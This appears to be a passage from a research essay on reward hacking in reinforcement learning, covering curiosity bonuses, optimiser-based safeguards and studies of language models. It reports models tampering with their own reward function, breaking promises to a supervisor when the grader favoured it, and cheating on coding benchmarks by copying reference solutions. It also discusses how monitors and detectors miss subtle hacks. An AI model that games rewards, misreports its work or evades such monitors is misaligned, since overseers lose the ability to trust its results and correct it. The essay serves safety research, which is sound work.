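Orseau's argument that manipulation can fake rewards but not knowledge applies to an ideal agent that never forgets. Neural networks do forget, so an agent might be able to collect the same reward repeatedly. For example, if a model's squared error in one room falls from 1 to 0.1 as the agent studies the room, and g tracks the error accurately, LPM gives a total reward of about log 10, or 2.3. If the model then forgets the first room while the agent is in a second, the agent isn't penalized, because LPM computes rewards only for transitions the agent observes. When the agent returns to the first room, it can earn the 2.3 again.

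*Curiosity-Critic* has the same weakness, because forgetting raises the current error while the estimated noise floor can stay low. Training on a large memory of old experience makes forgetting less likely. The noise tests above do not cover this loop, so it is unknown how easily an agent would learn it.

LPM's logarithm creates another loophole, because reducing the squared error from 0.001 to 0.0001 gives the same reward as reducing it from 1 to 0.1, even if the extra accuracy is useless. An agent could also find an endless supply of learnable but irrelevant material, such as a screen that shows a new simple pattern every hour. Even a perfect measure of information gain would reward it for staying, since it would learn something real each time.

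### Which fault each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Bonus rewards the wrong thing | Agent can inflate the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping, PBIM, GRM | Best policy unchanged, but training may still go wrong | Any gain cancels out later |
| ADOPS | Corrected where the critics know the task values | Corrected under the same condition |
| EIPO | Weight reduced once the extrinsic policy does better | Weight reduced under the same condition |
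| Decoupled RL | Final policy unaffected, but its data may be poor | Same as for a misspecified bonus |
| LPM, *Curiosity-Critic*, CIG | Noise no longer pays, but irrelevant learning does | Switching on noise no longer pays, but forgetting and relearning may |

None of these remedies corrects a fault in the extrinsic reward. Shaping, ADOPS and EIPO all treat that reward as the objective to preserve, and Decoupled RL trains its final policy on it alone. In *NetHack*, the agent that hallucinated the oracle was exploiting the task reward. A GRM version of the preference bonus would have left that exploit just as rewarding, and a policy trained only on the task reward could still have learned it from the exploring agent's experience.

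## The argument that the choice of optimiser can be a safeguard

Remedies that change the bonus often need information the designer lacks, such as the value of a goal that the agent has not yet found. A designer might therefore hope that a well-chosen learning algorithm will contain the remaining faults. In its strongest form, the argument promises protection only against particular faults, alongside other defences. It has five premises:

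1. A faulty incentive does harm only if the agent pursues it.
2. Some features of learning algorithms keep agents from pursuing it.
3. These features still work with longer training, more capable agents and new environments.
4. They suppress the unwanted behaviour more than the wanted behaviour.
5. Developers can tell whether the protection holds, and will notice if a change of settings removes it.

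The gridworld experiments give the argument some support. Rainbow ignored the button that disables interruptions, while A2C, trained on the same reward, learned to press it.

### Is reward the optimisation target?

The first premise is nearly true, since a loophole that no agent uses does no harm. But a widely varying bonus can also make value estimates too unstable for the agent to learn its task, even when the loophole is hidden.

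Researchers disagree about when trained agents pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained with policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE will generally not pursue reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can have only one of the two.

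Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying. Even if the robot later learns that pressing the button would produce reward, its training has given it no tendency to do so. Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the best policy do not change this, because they assume more thorough exploration than any real agent could carry out.

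Curiosity weakens this last point, because a novelty bonus rewards the agent for trying new things. An agent can also go wrong without aiming at reward. If it happens to stop in front of a noisy screen, each bonus strengthens its tendency to watch, just as the button strengthens tidying. Turner accepts that agents often find unintended ways to score well and says the claim was never about those. The argument therefore offers more reassurance about deliberate tampering than about misspecified bonuses.

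Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that a simple algorithm can train a network that itself learns to optimise reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers whose rewards occasionally swap. A network without memory, trained by REINFORCE while the left lever is better, keeps choosing left after a swap until further training changes its weights. A network with memory can also be given its past rewards as input. Once trained across many swaps, it changes levers after a few failures, even if its weights are frozen.

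If the better lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent, each failure multiplies the odds that the levers have been swapped by 4. Starting from odds of 1 to 500, an ideal player would change levers after the fifth failure. A network that behaves like this is tracking reward, although REINFORCE contains no model of the levers.

Turner is right that training on a reward does not by itself make reward the agent's goal. But as Branwen points out, an agent trained with a policy-gradient algorithm could still make reward its goal, because the result also depends on the network's memory and the variety of its training.

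Experiments on language models support parts of both views. Turner cites an Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a model trained on increasingly gameable tasks altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the training sequence artificial but reports that neither retraining on non-gaming behaviour nor harmlessness training eliminated the tampering.

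Turner conceded in 2025 that the original essay had overlooked pretraining. A language model already has a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen its reasoning about reward. *Demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* describes the same process.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far information about rewards changes behaviour. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each. One copy trained on invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

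For the version from late in the run, the first copy broke its promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more sensitive to what the grader rewards, although the study did not compare different learning algorithms. This sensitivity is also distinct from reward hacking. The same researchers explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a model can learn a narrow cheating habit without reasoning about reward, or reason about reward and still behave well.

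### Which incentives an algorithm can hide

The second premise holds for some incentives. An agent with a discount factor of zero gives no weight to delayed gains, and Q-learning can ignore interruptions. In both cases, the algorithm leaves some consequence of an action out of its estimates. It cannot leave out an immediate bonus in the same way, because an agent that did not respond to immediate reward would not learn its task either.

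Entropy regularisation, reward clipping and trust-region updates also leave such a bonus visible to the agent. At most, they weaken or slow its response.

The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards rules out protection against every possible fault. Defenders of the argument can reply that a designer only needs protection against the faults that occur. But choosing the right feature of the optimiser then requires knowing those faults, and a designer who knows them can often repair the bonus directly. The choice of optimiser helps most when a fault is known but hard to remove, such as noise that the designer cannot separate from useful observations.

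### Longer training and more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested what happens as agents become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt designed nine faulty task rewards for four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They used PPO for traffic control and pandemic policy, SAC for insulin dosing, and IMPALA, another actor-critic algorithm, for *Riverraid*. Within each environment, they kept the algorithm fixed and varied network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

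With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. In one traffic task, small networks merged their cars onto a motorway with little disruption, but networks above a certain size parked them on the slip road. Laidlaw and colleagues later found the same hack.

In the insulin task, the faulty reward measured health risk and the true reward measured cost to the patient. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. At the study's prices of $1,350 for a visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the larger networks must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit avoided.

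Other kinds of capability had similar effects. More precise control of the cars lowered true reward in traffic, and more accurate infection data lowered it slightly in the pandemic task. In *Riverraid*, longer training with one faulty reward first raised and then lowered the true reward. But when the game rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points, which were the true reward in that test.

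Reward hacking occurred under both PPO, which clips its updates, and SAC, which has an entropy bonus. The study never used both in the same environment, so its results cannot be used to rank them. It shows that, with the same algorithm and reward, a network can behave acceptably at one size and hack the reward at another. This is strong evidence against assuming that any protection from the optimiser will last.

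Recent studies of language models find that further reinforcement learning often increases reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) finds that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning than the closely related DeepSeek-V3, hacked substantially more on the same tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in one environment also cheated on other programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate on these problems rose from 4 to 41 per cent over two stages of training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that another model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning continued.

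However, the effect depends on what the training rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used programming tests that a model can pass only by cheating. After reinforcement learning on standard coding tasks, two models cheated less than before on one set of tests. On another set, their cheating rates were 0.5 and 6.4 per cent, compared with 52 and 13 per cent after training that rewarded cheating.

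Comparisons across released models also show no simple trend. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined successful attempts at software tasks for evidence of deliberate cheating, such as copying the reference solution from a project's history. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which they confirmed cheating.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model tested |
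|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24 | Fable 5: 73 | Fable 5.1: 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68 | GPT-6 Astra: 0 |

The newest models also solved fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains little of the fall in cheating. Fable 5 had cheated on 67 per cent of the tasks that Fable 5.1 solved. The cause of the fall cannot be determined from this comparison because the models ran under different conditions. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in hacking over time, and less hacking among more capable Anthropic reasoning models.

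None of these studies changed only the optimiser. Together with the results of Pan and colleagues, they suggest that greater capability does not always lead to more reward hacking, but that finding no reward hacking in a small agent is little evidence that a larger one will avoid it.

### Failing to find a hack and failing to learn

An algorithm can avoid a loophole just because it learns poorly. The fourth premise holds only if the algorithm reduces the unwanted behaviour more than the wanted behaviour.

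Slower learning alone does not meet this condition. Suppose an agent takes a useful action 1 per cent of the time in one situation and a harmful action 0.01 per cent of the time in another, and each update multiplies both probabilities by 1.2. After 25 updates, the useful action has a probability of about 95 per cent and the harmful one about 1 per cent. If each update multiplies them by 1.1 instead, the agent reaches almost the same point after 48 updates. The smaller steps delay both behaviours equally, so they do not change how much harmful behaviour accompanies a given level of useful behaviour.

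*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) classifies quantilisation and related methods as ways of limiting capabilities. To limit reward hacking more than ordinary success, a method has to rely on some difference between the two. Two recent algorithms, for example, check for suspiciously sharp increases in reward.

### Optimisers built to resist hacking

Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF (GAA) modifies PPO for language models trained on human preferences. At each position in a text, it estimates the advantage of the model's most probable token. If this advantage is far above the average for randomly sampled tokens, the update makes that token less likely. The reasoning is that a single token should rarely improve a text dramatically, so one that does is probably exploiting the reward.

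GAA's developer tested it on a small language model, GPT-2. The reward measured how positive a text was, up to about 0.5, but jumped to 1 if the text contained the word "Nietzsche". The developer trained 50 models with each method, and the word appeared in 26 per cent of texts from GAA models and 85 per cent of texts from ordinary PPO models.

GAA models mostly avoided the exploit until near the end of training, then began to use it, so their benefit was partly a delay. Both groups wrote equally positive texts when the developer removed the bonus word from the scoring, so the test does not show that GAA improves true performance. Training also took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long with GAA.

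GAA might penalise the wrong behaviour in an agent exploring a maze. Reaching a distant goal can bring a sudden, large reward after hundreds of steps without any, while watching a noisy screen gives a small, steady bonus. By GAA's standard, reaching the goal looks more like an exploit than watching the screen does.

**Gradient regularisation** uses a related idea. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a hacked reward often lies on a sharp peak, where a small change in the policy loses much of the reward. They maximise

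J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the network's weights, J is the expected reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty (it is not a discount factor here). The gradient is steep around a sharp peak, so the penalty steers training towards flatter ones. To apply it, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two, divided by the size of the move, gives the correction.

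The supporting proof assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards, so a training reward that differs greatly between two nearly identical answers must be wrong about at least one of them. The proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose from a finite set of tokens.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. In one condition, a program checked the answers, and in the other, a small language model that could see the correct answer graded them from 1 to 5. The table shows percentage accuracy on new questions. The results for the smaller model are averages over three runs.

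| Grader and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the language-model grader with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation raised its accuracy by 20 points under that grader, compared with 4 points under the program. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because the method reduced hacking while improving the wanted behaviour. The method also added little computing time, since most of the time went into generating answers.

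The grader still mattered more than the optimiser. For both model sizes, training with the program as grader and no penalty gave higher accuracy than training with the language-model grader and gradient regularisation. A designer who can replace a weak grader with a reliable check should therefore do so first.

The same study found a similar benefit from periodically resetting the reference policy. Training continued after the reward had stopped rising, which reduced the gradient and led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. With resets, a small model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent with a fixed reference policy. A larger model from another family scored about 82 per cent with either method. Resets can help with some reward models even though they remove any fixed limit on how far the policy can change in total.

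Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might favour a reward peak that is flat but wrong, and a noisy screen may be such a peak. In DeepSea, the agent must go right at every step, so an agent that makes a mistake on 5 per cent of steps reaches the goal of a 20-row grid in only 36 per cent of episodes. An agent that leaves a noisy screen equally often and then steps back loses only about 5 per cent of the bonus. If gradient regularisation favours policies that tolerate mistakes, it could favour watching the screen over finding the goal.

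### Whether developers would notice a failure

Small changes that developers might regard as routine can remove an optimiser's protection. Rainbow ignored interruptions only when its memory recorded the right moves. Adding population-based training revealed an incentive that a discount factor of zero had hidden.

Pan and colleagues tested whether automatic detectors could identify misbehaving policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compared a policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. A detector's score was how often it ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Every detector they report scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks. Detection is hardest when behaviour changes abruptly, because the change is hard to predict from earlier results.

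Tests can also miss rare failures. An agent that hacks its reward in 3 per cent of independent runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without doing so. Those runs are also weak evidence about other network sizes or environments.

The best response is to repeat the tests after every change. In three case studies by Luo and colleagues, blocking a known exploit was not always enough, because agents could reach the same protected information by another route. The researchers therefore replayed old exploits and tried new ones. A developer who changes an optimiser could do the same by rerunning known traps, such as the noisy screen, and searching for new ones. The fifth premise is reasonable only for developers who do this and can measure the true reward in their tests.

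### Guarantees, delays and lower rates

A safeguard is most valuable when it guarantees a limit on harm and the assumptions behind that guarantee hold. The guarantee for Q-learning under reward poisoning requires a small bonus, which may be too small to encourage exploration. The guarantee for quantilisers requires a trusted base distribution, which an agent that has just started exploring may not have. Neither guarantee automatically extends to a neural network with a changing novelty bonus.

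A delay is useful only if someone checks the agent in time and is willing to stop training. A developer who checks every 30 updates could miss the whole rise of a harmful action if that rise takes 25 updates, but not if it takes 48. PPO's small steps and GAA's late onset of hacking give developers time to intervene, but they only postpone the harm if no one does.

The value of a lower hacking rate depends on how much harm each case does. If a curious agent wastes one game at a noisy screen, halving the rate halves the loss. For an irreversible act, even a very low rate may be too high. At the reward-tampering study's rate of 8 in 33,000, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 91 per cent chance of including at least one case.

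Combining such an optimiser with a monitor helps most if the optimiser prevents failures that the monitor misses. Suppose an agent hacks in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and a monitor catches the 90 obvious cases but misses the 10 subtle ones. An optimiser that prevents 80 of the obvious cases reduces the hacking rate by 80 per cent, but 10 cases still escape the monitor. An optimiser that prevents only 5 of the subtle cases would halve the number that escape.
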